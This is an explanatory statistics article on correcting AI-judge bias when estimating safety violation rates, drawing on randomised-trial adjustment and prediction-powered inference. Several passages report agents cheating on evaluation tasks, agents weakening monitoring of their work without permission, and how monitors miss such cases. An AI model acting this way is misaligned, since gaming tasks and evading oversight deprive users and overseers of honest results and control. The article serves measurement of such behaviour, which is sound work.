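# Estimating safety evaluation rates with a biased AI judge: when randomisation and regression adjustment keep the estimate valid

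## Violation rates, AI judges and what a biased judge does to the number

Developers and outside testers often summarise an AI model's safety with a violation rate, which is the share of its responses, in a stated set or population, that break a rule. The rule might forbid help with chemical weapons or cheating on a programming task. In December 2026 the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the specialist company Gray Swan, reported cheating in 0.8% of agent runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

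Calculating a violation rate requires a verdict on every response, and people are too slow and expensive to read tens of thousands of them. Evaluators therefore commonly use a judge, an AI model that scores each response, here as violating (1) or not violating (0). People may then read a small subset of the same responses, called the labelled subsample. Their verdicts, the human labels, determine whether a judge's score counts as right or wrong.

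AI judges make mistakes, which creates a problem similar to one in randomised experiments such as drug trials. An analyst there can use a prediction of each patient's outcome to estimate the drug's effect more precisely. Even a very poor prediction leaves the estimate correct on average, because patients are assigned to the drug at random. The same guarantee holds for a violation rate based on a poor judge and a limited number of human labels if the responses people label are chosen at random. Randomising prompts or users between models is not enough, because the judge's errors remain in the scores.

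### Which rate, and over which responses

"Violation rate" can mean the share of violations in a fixed set, such as 10,000 responses a model has already given, or the rate in a population, such as all the responses the model would give to prompts of a certain kind. If people read and judged every response in the set correctly, they would know the first rate exactly, but the second would still be uncertain because another sample of prompts would have produced a somewhat different count.

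It is easy to mistake the rate on a set of test scenarios for the rate on the wider set of tasks they are meant to represent. Gray Swan describes its test as measuring how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, but the published figure is a mean over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. How well the scenarios represent ordinary tasks depends on how Gray Swan chose them, and careful grading cannot establish it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the same caution about a study of exam-style questions. The intervals apply to those questions, and extending them further requires assuming that the questions represent a broader population.

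The violation rate can depend heavily on the choice of population. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, applied AI judges to real coding sessions from two sources. One behaviour it measured was "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens the review or monitoring of its work without the user's permission. The judge found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own traffic.

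An estimate is unbiased if it is correct on average over repetitions of the random step used to produce it. That step might be drawing prompts from a population or choosing responses for people to label, and a claim of unbiasedness means little unless the step is specified. Coverage is the proportion of these repetitions in which an interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but the example below shows that it may not.

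### From the true rate to the flagged share

Suppose model A gives 10,000 responses and 400 of them violate the rule, so the true rate is 4.0%. The evaluator does not know this rate. A judge reads all 10,000 responses. It flags 75% of the violating responses (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the non-violating ones (its specificity).

| | Violating | Not violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 300 | 480 | 780 |
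| Judge passes | 100 | 9,120 | 9,220 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 780 responses, 300 correctly and 480 incorrectly. An evaluator who reports the flagged share as the violation rate will publish 7.8% for a model whose true rate is 4.0%.

This judge's score matches the human verdict on 9,420 of 10,000 responses, or 94.2%. A judge that passed every response without reading it would do better, matching on 96%. When violations are rare, overall agreement mostly reflects how many responses are non-violating.

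The same bookkeeping gives a general formula. Write θ for the true violation rate and p for the share that the judge flags. Flags come from two places. Violating responses make up a share θ of the total, and the judge flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Non-violating responses make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives

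p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity).

With the example's numbers, p = 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.030 + 0.048 = 0.078.

Fiedler starts from this formula, as do Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Both write it for the share of correct answers rather than violations, which does not change the algebra. Both also take the human label as the truth; Lee and colleagues assume that people do not disagree, or that a protocol fixed in advance resolves their disagreements. Both point out that the raw judge rate estimates p, not the quantity of interest, θ. Fiedler adds that reporting judge outputs without correction or confidence intervals has become common practice.

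Subtracting θ from both sides shows where the error comes from:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − specificity) − θ(1 − sensitivity).

The first term is the share of wrong flags and the second is the share of missed violations. In the example these are 4.8% and 1.0%, which leaves an error of 3.8 percentage points. The size of this error can also be calculated from the residual for each response, which is the human label minus the judge score. The residual is −1 for each of the 480 wrong flags, +1 for each of the 100 misses, and 0 everywhere else, so its mean over the 10,000 responses is −0.038. For estimating a rate, a judge is biased when its mean residual is not zero.

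So a judge can make many mistakes and still have no bias, provided that wrong flags and misses are equally common. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. The flagged share is too high when the true rate lies below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low when it lies above. For the example's judge the crossing point is 0.05 / 0.30, or 16.7%. (Fiedler writes that the raw rate is unbiased only for a perfect judge. That holds as a statement about all possible true rates, but at this one point an imperfect judge gets the rate right too.) Any model that violates the rule less often than about one time in six will therefore look worse than it is.

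This kind of cancellation is fragile. If the judge's specificity rises to 99% and its sensitivity stays at 75%, the flagged share for model A becomes 3.96%. This almost exactly matches the true rate, although the judge still misses a quarter of the violations and about a quarter of its flags are wrong. If the developer then retrains the model and the true rate falls to 1.0%, the same judge flags 1.74%. An evaluator who had found that the judge's rate agreed with the human rate on the first model would have had no warning of this overestimate.

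The formula also shows how a judge distorts the scale. Rearranged, it reads

p = (1 − specificity) + θ · (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The first term sets a minimum, so with the original judge, a model that never broke the rule would still show a rate of 5.0%. The bracket, known as Youden's J, is 0.70 in the example, so each percentage point of real change appears as 0.7 of a point. Together, these two effects make improvements look smaller than they are. If a new safeguard halved model A's violations from 4.0% to 2.0%, the flagged share would fall from 7.8% to 6.4%, an apparent reduction of 18% instead of the real 50%.

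### Published rates and the human checks behind them

Specificity matters most when rates are as low as those now on record. Even a judge with a specificity of 98.1% would flag 1.9% of sessions, which is Zhang's figure, if none of them contained the behaviour. Zhang's procedure for writing the judge's rubric aimed in particular to avoid false positives in severe cases. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, drafted the rubric, and people reviewed it and rewrote it by hand where needed.

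The second source of sessions, Transluce's traffic, had a rate of 0.0% in 3,671 sessions, so the judge flagged at most one of them. If most of those sessions were clean, the judge's specificity there was above 99.9%. It may have been lower on SWE-chat, where the users and projects were different, but the result is evidence against the judge flagging a steady 2% of sessions from any source.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a different set of checks in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). An AI monitor read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions in cybersecurity tests and marked attempts to go outside the task's scope or break its rules. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and ran it on cheating cases that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. Every model analysed sometimes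 attempted to cheat. AISI asks readers to treat the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances.

Reading a flagged share as a lower bound also requires wrong flags to be rarer than missed violations, because missed violations push the rate down and wrong flags push it up. In the example, the judge misses 100 violations, so the flagged share would fall below the true rate only if the judge wrongly flagged fewer than 100 of the 9,600 non-violating responses. That requires a specificity of about 99%. AISI's monitor may well meet the equivalent standard after several rounds of revision, but AISI gives no false-positive rate that would confirm it.

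Reviewing every flag by hand gives a lower bound on the violation rate. The US standards institute NIST did this when it searched for cheating in its past evaluations, with people validating each instance of successful cheating that it reported. NIST describes its figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. For model A, a manual review would remove the 480 wrong flags and leave 300, for a rate of 3.0%. The error is now smaller, but the rate is too low instead of too high, because 100 violations are among the 9,220 responses that the judge passed and nobody reviewed.

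Gray Swan's front page does not describe how the company decided that a run counted as cheating, or what human checks it used. Faisal reports an interval for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1% with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. Such intervals normally show how much the result would vary with another draw of runs or scenarios, but they do not normally account for grading errors.

Some AI judges may be accurate enough that their bias matters little. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating in programming tasks, compared an AI judge with human review and reports that the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. But a violation rate also has to count the ambiguous cases, and a few percent of doubtful responses can outnumber the real violations.

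### More judged responses do not help

Because AI judging is inexpensive, evaluators may respond to an uncertain rate by judging more responses. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the violation rate in a population of prompts where the true rate is 4.0%, using a judge with the accuracy given above. The table shows the usual 95% interval around a flagged share of 7.8%, and how often intervals built this way would contain the true rate if the evaluator repeated the exercise with fresh prompts.

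| Responses judged | 95% interval | Coverage of the true 4.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% to 13.1% | about 74% |
| 1,000 | 6.1% to 9.5% | below 1% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% to 8.3% | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 7.6% to 8.0% | practically zero |

With 100 responses, the interval is so wide that it often includes the true rate, θ, despite the judge's bias. As the number of responses grows, the interval narrows around 7.8%. It is still a valid interval for p, the share of responses the judge would flag, but it has almost no chance of containing θ. Collecting more data therefore makes the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate.

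The problem is even clearer in a fixed set, where there is no sampling uncertainty. The judge has scored all 10,000 of model A's responses, so the flagged share is exactly 7.8%. Any difference between that share and the true violation rate comes from the judge's errors, and only people's verdicts can show how large it is.

Suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 responses, chosen at random. About 40 of them will be violations, and that share is an unbiased estimate of the true rate even without the judge, though a rough one, with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points either way. The judge will have flagged about 78 of the same 1,000 responses. That is roughly 38 more flags than violations, so an evaluator can subtract about 3.8 percentage points from the 7.8%.

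## How randomisation protects a regression-adjusted treatment effect

An evaluator can subtract 3.8 points from the judge's rate because people read a random sample of 1,000 responses. Random assignment likewise keeps a trial's estimated effect valid when an analyst adjusts it with a prediction that may be badly wrong. A drug trial with four patients shows how this works.

### Four patients and six possible trials

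Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. A value of 1 means recovery and 0 means no recovery. The last column of the table is m, a prediction of each patient's recovery that an obviously broken model made before the trial.

| Patient | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect of the drug | Prediction m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
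| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

The drug helps only patient 2, so it raises the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, an average treatment effect of 0.25. A real researcher never sees this whole table, because each patient either takes the drug or does not, and only one of the two outcomes happens.

The standard estimate is the difference in means. The researcher gives the drug to two patients chosen at random, then subtracts the control group's recovery rate from the treated group's. Because every patient is equally likely to receive the drug, on average the treated group's rate equals the mean of Y(1) across all the patients and the control group's rate equals the mean of Y(0). The difference is therefore unbiased. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan, 2025) explains that this holds whether the researcher is studying only the patients in the trial or a larger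 population from which they are a random sample.

Chance can still put the patients with better prospects in one group. An analyst who has predictions can measure that imbalance and subtract it:

adjusted estimate = (Ȳ_T − Ȳ_C) − (m̄_T − m̄_C).

Bars denote averages, T the treated group, and C the control group. The first bracket is the difference in means. The second is a correction that uses only the predictions, and it averages to zero over all possible assignments.

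The proof is short. Suppose n₁ of n patients receive the drug, and let D_i be 1 if patient i is one of them and 0 if not. The treated group's mean prediction is

m̄_T = (1/n₁) Σ D_i m_i.

Patient i receives the drug in a fraction n₁/n of the possible assignments, and the patient's prediction, m_i, is the same in all of them. Averaging the treated group's mean prediction, (1/n₁) Σ D_i m_i, over assignments therefore replaces D_i with n₁/n and gives (1/n) Σ m_i, the mean prediction for everyone in the trial. The control group's mean prediction has the same average by the same argument, so the difference between the two groups' mean predictions is zero on average.

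This proof does not depend on how accurate the predictions are. With four patients, there are only six ways to choose the two who receive the drug, so we can easily check the result by listing them all.

| Patients who receive the drug | Difference in means | m̄_T − m̄_C | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 4 | −4.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
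| 2 and 4 | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | −4 | 5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The adjusted estimate averages exactly 0.25, the true effect, because randomisation stops a bad predictor from biasing it. But the predictor can still add noise, and here it adds so much that the estimate is useless in practice. The standard deviation is 3.75, compared with 0.48 for the plain difference in means, and five of the six values are impossible for a difference between two recovery rates.

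An AI model might predict each patient's recovery with the drug, m(1), and without it, m(0). The analyst can estimate the average of Y(1) as the mean of m(1) over all patients plus the mean error, Y − m(1), in the treated group. The same steps with m(0) and the control group give the average of Y(0), and subtracting this from the first average gives the effect. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) call this the model-assisted estimator and show that it is also the difference in means plus a correction that averages zero, so the estimate remains valid however biased the model's predictions are. In *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for participants drawn from a larger population.

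### What the proof requires

The proof relies on known probabilities of treatment, on predictions that the assignment cannot change, and on correctly recorded outcomes.

Replacing D_i with n₁/n works only if every patient has the same chance of receiving the drug. If the chances differ, the analyst has to know them and weight by their inverse, or compare patients only with others who had the same chance. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) reanalysed a trial in which the chances differed. The trial made randomly chosen scientific papers free to read and counted citations three years later. It made 12% of the papers in *Science* free but 49% of those in *Genetics*, and papers in *Science* gather far more citations. Pooling the journals and comparing means would probably have made open access seem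 to reduce citations, because *Science* accounted for a smaller share of the free papers than of the rest. Lowe and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing each journal separately.

The predictions also must not depend on the random assignment. Suppose a model is given the trial's results and so predicts every observed outcome perfectly. Then m̄_T − m̄_C equals Ȳ_T − Ȳ_C, and the adjusted estimate is always zero, however well the drug works. Predictions that use a measurement taken after treatment starts can cause a milder version of the same problem.

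Such leaks are a practical worry with language models because their training data may include a published trial's results. Lowe and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compare pairs of abstracts, and they checked for leakage in two ways. First, they asked the model where to submit each of the *Science* papers. It never suggested *Science* without a list of options, and it picked it only 12% of the time from a list of four journals. Second, they compared a score for expected citations, which leaked results should help most, with ten scores for qualities such as writing and title catchiness. The ten quality scores improved precision more.

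That second check is weak because it compares ten scores with one. In all five journals, the citation score correlated more strongly with actual citations than any single quality score listed. This would be unsurprising with or without a leak, so it provides little evidence either way.

Randomisation does not correct errors in Y. If a drug trial measures recovery with a faulty test, the difference in means is an unbiased estimate of the drug's effect on the test result, which may differ from its effect on recovery. The same problem arises when an AI judge's scores replace human verdicts in a comparison of two models. Arbour and colleagues' guarantee covers predictions used only for adjustment. They point to a separate literature on AI-generated outcomes, where prediction errors can bias the estimate.

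### Estimating how much to adjust

The broken model added so much noise because the estimator took its predictions at face value. A more careful analyst would multiply the correction by some number b:

(Ȳ_T − Ȳ_C) − b(m̄_T − m̄_C).

Any b chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because b times something that averages zero still averages zero. Setting b to 0 gives the difference in means, and setting it to 1 gives the unscaled estimator used so far. Regression adjustment instead estimates b from the trial's data, as the slope of the outcome on the prediction within the groups. This lets the analyst use a predictor, such as age, that is on a different scale from the outcome.

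In the four-patient trial, a regression with one slope for both groups reduces the standard deviation from 3.75 to 0.42, slightly lower than with no adjustment. Even this predictor contains some information, because patients with high predictions tend not to recover, and the slope is therefore negative in five assignments and zero in the sixth. But the six estimates now average 0.41 instead of 0.25. The slope and the imbalance it multiplies both depend on which patients received the drug, so their product need not average zero even though the imbalance does.

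Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, made this bias part of an influential critique. Regression assumes that the outcome is a straight-line function of the treatment and the predictor, with the same coefficients for everyone, and Freedman pointed out that random assignment does nothing to make this true. One of the examples is a trial with six subjects, in which one subject receives treatment A, one receives B and four receive C. C raises every subject's outcome by exactly 2 compared with A, but over all possible assignments the regression estimate averages only 0.72. (Freedman's own enumeration covers 15 assignments. There are actually 30, because the subjects who receive A and B can trade places, and 0.72 is the average over all of them.)

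Trials this small are rare, and in larger trials the bias soon becomes negligible relative to the standard error, because the bias falls in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, estimated the bias in an experiment that offered college students money for good grades. With 157 men in the two groups compared, the estimated bias was about −0.0002 on a four-point grade scale, and the standard error was 0.146.

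Freedman also identified two problems that persist in large samples. Regression adjustment can make an estimate less precise than the plain difference in means, and the usual regression formula can give the wrong standard error. In one of Freedman's examples, the true variance of the estimated effect is 6/n, but the usual formula gives 8/n, or 5/n if outcomes vary less under a third treatment that is not part of the comparison.

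Lin showed how to fix both problems, using an analogy with a 1937 study of leaves. Weighing a leaf is quick but measuring its area is slow, so the researcher weighed every leaf on a plant and measured the area of only a small sample. If the measured leaves happen to be lighter than average, their mean area is probably too low, and the researcher can use the slope of area on weight to work out how much to add. A trial contains two such samples, and each needs its own slope. The researcher sees Y(1) for the treated group, which is a random sample of the patients, and Y(0) for the control group, which is also a random sample.

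One shared slope can badly distort the adjustment when the groups differ in size. In Lin's example, the slope is 10 in group A and 2 in group B, and nine-tenths of the subjects are in A. If A's mean prediction is 1 below the overall mean, B's must be 9 above it. The right adjustment adds 10 to A's mean outcome and subtracts 18 from B's, which changes the estimated effect by 28. The slope from a pooled regression is about 9.2, because most of the data come from A. Using that slope for both groups changes the estimate by about 92.

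Lin's solution is to regress Y on D, z and D × (z − z̄), where z is the predictor and z̄ is its mean over everyone in the trial. The coefficient on D is the adjusted effect, and it equals the gap at z̄ between separate lines fitted to each group. In large samples, this estimate is always at least as precise as the difference in means, even if the true relationship is far from linear. In a simulation with a strongly curved relationship and 750 of 1,000 subjects in one group, the standard deviation was 0.093 for the difference in means, 0.171 for the pooled regression and 0.081 for the regression with separate slopes. With equal groups, the two regressions were equally precise.

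For the standard error, Lin recommends the "robust" or Huber–White formula, which does not require the regression model to be correct. In large samples it is either right or somewhat too large, because the true variance depends partly on how much the drug's effect differs between patients, which no trial can measure when each patient shows only one outcome. Bai and colleagues warn that the resulting interval can be too narrow when researchers want to generalise to a larger population, because the robust formula for Lin's regression treats z̄ as a fixed number, although another sample of patients would have a different mean.

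Lin still agrees with Freedman that researchers should report the unadjusted estimate first, because then nobody can suspect them of trying several adjustments and reporting only the most favourable result.

### Predictors trained on the trial's own outcomes

So far the predictions have come from outside the trial, with at most one or two slopes estimated from the trial's data. An analyst may also want to train a flexible model, such as a random forest, on the trial's own patients. Such a model can partly memorise its training data. Its prediction for patient 2 then reflects patient 2's own outcome, which depends on whether patient 2 received the drug. The prediction therefore depends on the assignment, so the proof no longer applies.

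Cross-fitting solves this by never predicting a patient's outcome with a model that learned from that patient. *High-dimensional regression adjustments in randomized experiments* (Wager et al., 2016) proposes a version called cross-estimation. The analyst divides the patients into, say, five parts, trains the predictor on four of them, and calculates the adjusted difference in the fifth. The analyst repeats this for each part and averages the five results, weighted by size. The predictor used in each part is trained only on other patients, so reshuffling who receives the drug in that part would not change it, and the correction averages zero again. The estimate is therefore exactly unbiased, whereas fitting a slope to all the data at once gives an estimate that is only approximately unbiased.

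Random forests allow a shortcut because each tree leaves out some of the patients, so the analyst can predict a patient's outcome using only the trees that left that patient out. The prediction still depends slightly on the patient's assignment, because leaving out a treated patient means the forest has one fewer patient to train on when predicting outcomes under the drug. Wager and colleagues prove that the resulting bias shrinks faster than the standard error.

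Wager and colleagues also tested the method on a survey experiment whose answer they effectively knew. The General Social Survey asked 28,646 Americans whether the country spends too much on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", with the wording assigned at random. The wording changed the share who said yes by 35 percentage points. They drew 1,000 subsamples of 2,000 people and calculated a 95% interval from each. The intervals contained the true effect 96.3% of the time with no adjustment, 96.5% with a regularised linear regression and 95.3% with a random forest. Both adjustments shortened the intervals slightly.

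Predictions from a language model that has not learned from the trial's outcomes need no cross-fitting because, as Arbour and colleagues point out, they are fixed in advance, like a patient's age. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the prompt includes examples from the trial, the predictions depend on the outcomes of the patients in those examples, and therefore on one another. Its method averages predictions over several random sets of examples and combines this with cross-fitting. A researcher can also bias the estimate by rewriting the prompt until the estimated effect looks right, so Arbour and colleagues advise settling the whole procedure in advance.

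### When adjustment improves precision

Whether an adjustment is worth making depends on its design effect, which is the variance of the adjusted estimate divided by the variance of the unadjusted one. A design effect of 0.8 means the same precision with 20% fewer participants. For one group's mean, the unscaled estimator in effect averages Y − m instead of Y, so its design effect is

Var(Y − m) / Var(Y) = [Var(Y) − 2 Cov(Y, m) + Var(m)] / Var(Y).

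This is below 1 only if Var(m) is less than 2 Cov(Y, m), or in other words if

Cov(Y, m) / Var(m) > 1/2.

The ratio on the left is the slope from regressing outcomes on predictions. If a model's predicted recovery rate is 10 percentage points higher for one group of patients than for another, the unscaled estimator helps only if the first group's actual recovery rate is more than 5 points higher.

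Arbour and colleagues give a simpler formula for the case where predictions and outcomes have equal variance. If ρ is their correlation within a group, the unscaled estimator has a design effect of 2(1 − ρ), so it helps only when ρ is above 0.5. With the best possible slope, the design effect is 1 − ρ², which is never above 1. This second formula also holds when the variances differ, provided the sample is large enough for the estimated slope to be close to the best one.

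| Correlation ρ | Unscaled, equal variances: 2(1 − ρ) | Best slope: 1 − ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The threshold of 0.5 can mislead, because useful predictions often vary less than outcomes. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, 30% of the patients with a predicted 30% chance of recovery do recover, and likewise at every other level. The slope is then exactly 1, and the unscaled estimator does as well as one that uses the best slope, even if ρ is only 0.1. The unscaled estimator is harmful when the model spreads its predictions further apart than the outcomes justify.

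Arbour and colleagues found this in two survey experiments with 600 people each, one on organ donation and one on green energy. Both tested whether people choose differently when they have to opt out instead of opting in. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read a long profile of each participant and predicted that person's choice under both wordings. The correlation between predicted and actual choices was about 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy. The unscaled estimator increased the variance by 36% in the organ donation experiment and 8% in the green energy experiment.

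With equal variances, the formula would have given increases of 74% and 26%. The actual increases were smaller, which suggests that the predictions varied somewhat less than the choices did. Working backwards gives slopes of roughly 0.17 and 0.44, both below the threshold of one half.

Their regression results need more caution. Their formula for the version with estimated slopes is correct, because it compares each group's mean prediction with the mean over all participants. But the regression they show for calculating it first subtracts each group's mean prediction from the predictions in that group. Both groups then have a mean prediction of zero, so there is no imbalance left to correct and the coefficient on treatment is just the unadjusted difference in means.

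The published estimates fit this explanation. The unadjusted effects are 0.044 for organ donation and 0.247 for green energy, and all three regressions in each experiment give the same figures to three decimal places. In a third experiment, on search rankings at an online platform, the unadjusted estimate and all three regressions all give 0.0380. Yet the unscaled estimator moved the effects in the two survey experiments to 0.072 and 0.269, which shows that the predictions there were clearly out of balance. If the slopes were similar in both groups, a correct regression should have moved the unadjusted effects by about 0.005 and 0.010.

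The regression still produces a smaller standard error, because the predictions explain some of the variation within each group. That standard error is right for an estimate that uses the predictions to correct the imbalance, but it makes the interval too narrow when applied to the plain difference in means. The reported variance reductions of 2.1% and 13.7% are close to ρ², so they are reasonable forecasts of what a correct regression would achieve, but the published estimates do not have that extra precision. The problem does not affect the increases of 36% and 8%, which do not depend on this regression.

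In the correct version, which follows Lin, the analyst regresses Y on D, m − m̄ and D × (m − m̄), where m̄ is the mean prediction over everyone in the trial. If there are separate predictions for treatment, m(1), and control, m(0), the analyst subtracts the full-sample mean of m(1) from each treated participant's m(1), and the full-sample mean of m(0) from each control participant's m(0).

Other methods also choose the size of the correction from the data. Ruan and colleagues use the same ratio of covariance to variance, but let it differ between kinds of patient, because a language model may predict outcomes much better for some kinds than for others. De Bartolomeis and colleagues combine several models' predictions with a conventional regression, choosing the weights that give the lowest estimated variance. In experiments cut down to 75 participants, their method matched the precision of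 the standard estimate with up to 20% fewer people.

How much a predictor helps a trial depends on what it adds to the information researchers already have. The original trial of the papers in *Science* had recorded only four basic facts about each paper, and Lowe and colleagues found that scores based on the abstracts improved precision as much as nearly 50% more papers would have. The same model gave no improvement in a study of reoffending, which is hard to predict. In a trial of an algebra course, the researchers already had each student's score on an earlier test, and the model's predictions helped only as much as about 3% more students would have.

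## Random labelling in place of random treatment

Having people label a random sample of responses is in effect running one half of a randomised trial. In the drug trial, patients were randomly assigned to take the drug, and the researcher saw recovery with the drug, Y(1), only for those patients. In the evaluation, responses are randomly chosen for labelling, and the evaluator sees a human label only for those responses. The judge's score takes the place of the prediction, because it exists for every response, labelled or not.

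| Randomised trial | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | Response |
| Patient takes the drug | Response goes to a person |
| Y(1), the outcome with the drug | Human label |
| Prediction m | Judge score |
| Mean of Y(1) over all patients | Violation rate in the full set |
| Mean of Y − m in the treated group | Mean residual in the labelled subsample |
| Control group and Y(0) | No counterpart |

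The evaluator wants to estimate one mean, the violation rate, rather than a difference between two means, so nothing in the evaluation corresponds to a control group. In the leaf study that Lin described, weight corresponds to the judge score and area to the human label.

### A proof that covers every judge

Suppose the full set contains N responses and the evaluator picks n of them at random for people to label. Write f_i for the judge's score on response i, Y_i for the label a person gives or would give it, and let D_i be 1 if the evaluator picks response i and 0 if not. The difference estimator is

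estimate = (1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ D_i (Y_i − f_i).

The first term is the flagged share, which the evaluator knows exactly. The second is the mean residual in the labelled subsample. Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI), after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). That paper also extended the method to medians and regression coefficients.

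Each response appears in a fraction n/N of the possible samples, so averaging over the samples replaces D_i with n/N, and the second term becomes (1/N) Σ (Y_i − f_i). Adding the first term cancels every f_i and leaves (1/N) Σ Y_i, the violation rate.

The proof needs no assumption about the quality of the judge's scores, because the scores cancel. In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, Lee and Kim (2026) prove a more general version that covers any fixed predictor and many quantities besides means.

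As before, model A has 10,000 responses, 400 of which are violations. The table compares the full set with one possible sample of 1,000 for people to read.

| | Full set of 10,000 | Expected in 1,000 | This sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 400 | 40 | 43 |
| Violations the judge flags | 300 | 30 | 33 |
| Violations the judge misses | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong flags | 480 | 48 | 50 |
| All flags | 780 | 78 | 83 |

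People find violations in 4.3% of the sample, and the judge flags 8.3% of the same responses. The mean residual is therefore −4.0 percentage points, and the estimate is

7.8 + (4.3 − 8.3) = 3.8%.

We can also read this as an adjustment to the human rate. The judge flags 8.3% of the sample but 7.8% of the full set, so the sample probably has a slightly higher violation rate than the full set. The estimator subtracts this 0.5-point difference from the 4.3% that people found.

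This estimate is closer to the true 4.0% than the one from the human labels alone, but only by chance. Over repeated samples, its standard error is 0.71 percentage points, compared with 0.59 for the human labels alone. About 38% of the responses the judge flags are violations, as are 1% of those it passes, so the slope of human label on judge score is 0.37. An unscaled correction improves precision only if this slope is above one half.

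The guarantee holds even for a judge that is always wrong. Such a judge would flag all 9,600 non-violating responses and pass all 400 violations, for a flagged share of 96%. In a typical sample of 1,000, the residual is +1 for 40 responses and −1 for the other 960, which averages −92 points, and 96 − 92 gives the correct 4%. In the sample with 43 violations, the same calculation gives 4.6%, so the error is 0.6 points, double the 0.3 from human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes poor predictions as merely failing to improve efficiency, which understates the harm they can do in this form of the estimator.

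### Weighting the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with unhelpful judges by giving the scores a weight, λ:

estimate = Ȳ_labelled + λ (f̄_all − f̄_labelled).

Bars again denote averages. With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it is the violation rate among the labelled responses, without using the judge. In the sample above, λ = 0.5 gives 4.3 + 0.5 × (7.8 − 8.3), or 4.05%.

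The estimate is unbiased for any λ the evaluator fixes in advance, as with b in the drug trial, because the bracket averages to zero. Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data*, make the same connection to adjusted estimates in clinical trials.

The weight λ can be negative. The proof does not need λ to lie between 0 and 1, although *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) restricts it to that range. For the judge that is always wrong, λ = −1 gives exactly 4.0% in every sample, because its scores are the human labels reversed.

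Analysts usually estimate λ from the labelled responses. This introduces a small bias, as estimating the slope does in the drug trial, but the bias is negligible in large samples.

### What the evaluator has to get right

Every response must have a nonzero chance of being selected for human labelling, and the evaluator must know that chance. The proof above assumes equal chances; when they differ, the evaluator has to weight each residual by the inverse of its response's chance. If people read only the 780 flagged responses, the mean residual is −480/780, or −61.5 points, and the unweighted formula gives a violation rate of −53.7%. Weighting cannot correct this, because the 100 missed violations had no chance of being selected.

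Gronsbell and colleagues assume that outcomes are "missing completely at random", meaning that whether a case has a label is unrelated to anything about the case. An evaluator can make this true by using a random number generator to choose which responses to label, whereas researchers using existing measurements from a medical database can only hope that it is true. The evaluator can either pick exactly 1,000 responses at random or give each one a separate 10% chance, because both procedures make every group of a given size equally likely.

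Selecting a response for labelling must also leave the response and its judge score unchanged. The person and the judge must read the same response, so the evaluator cannot generate a new one for the person to label. The more likely failure is that the human labels influence the judge. Suppose an evaluator puts the 1,000 labelled responses into the judge's prompt as examples, and the judge then reproduces those labels but scores the other 9,000 responses as before. The residuals in the labelled subsample are all zero, so the correction is zero too. The judge flags 43 labelled responses and 697 others, and the evaluator reports 7.4%, almost as bad as the uncorrected 7.8%.

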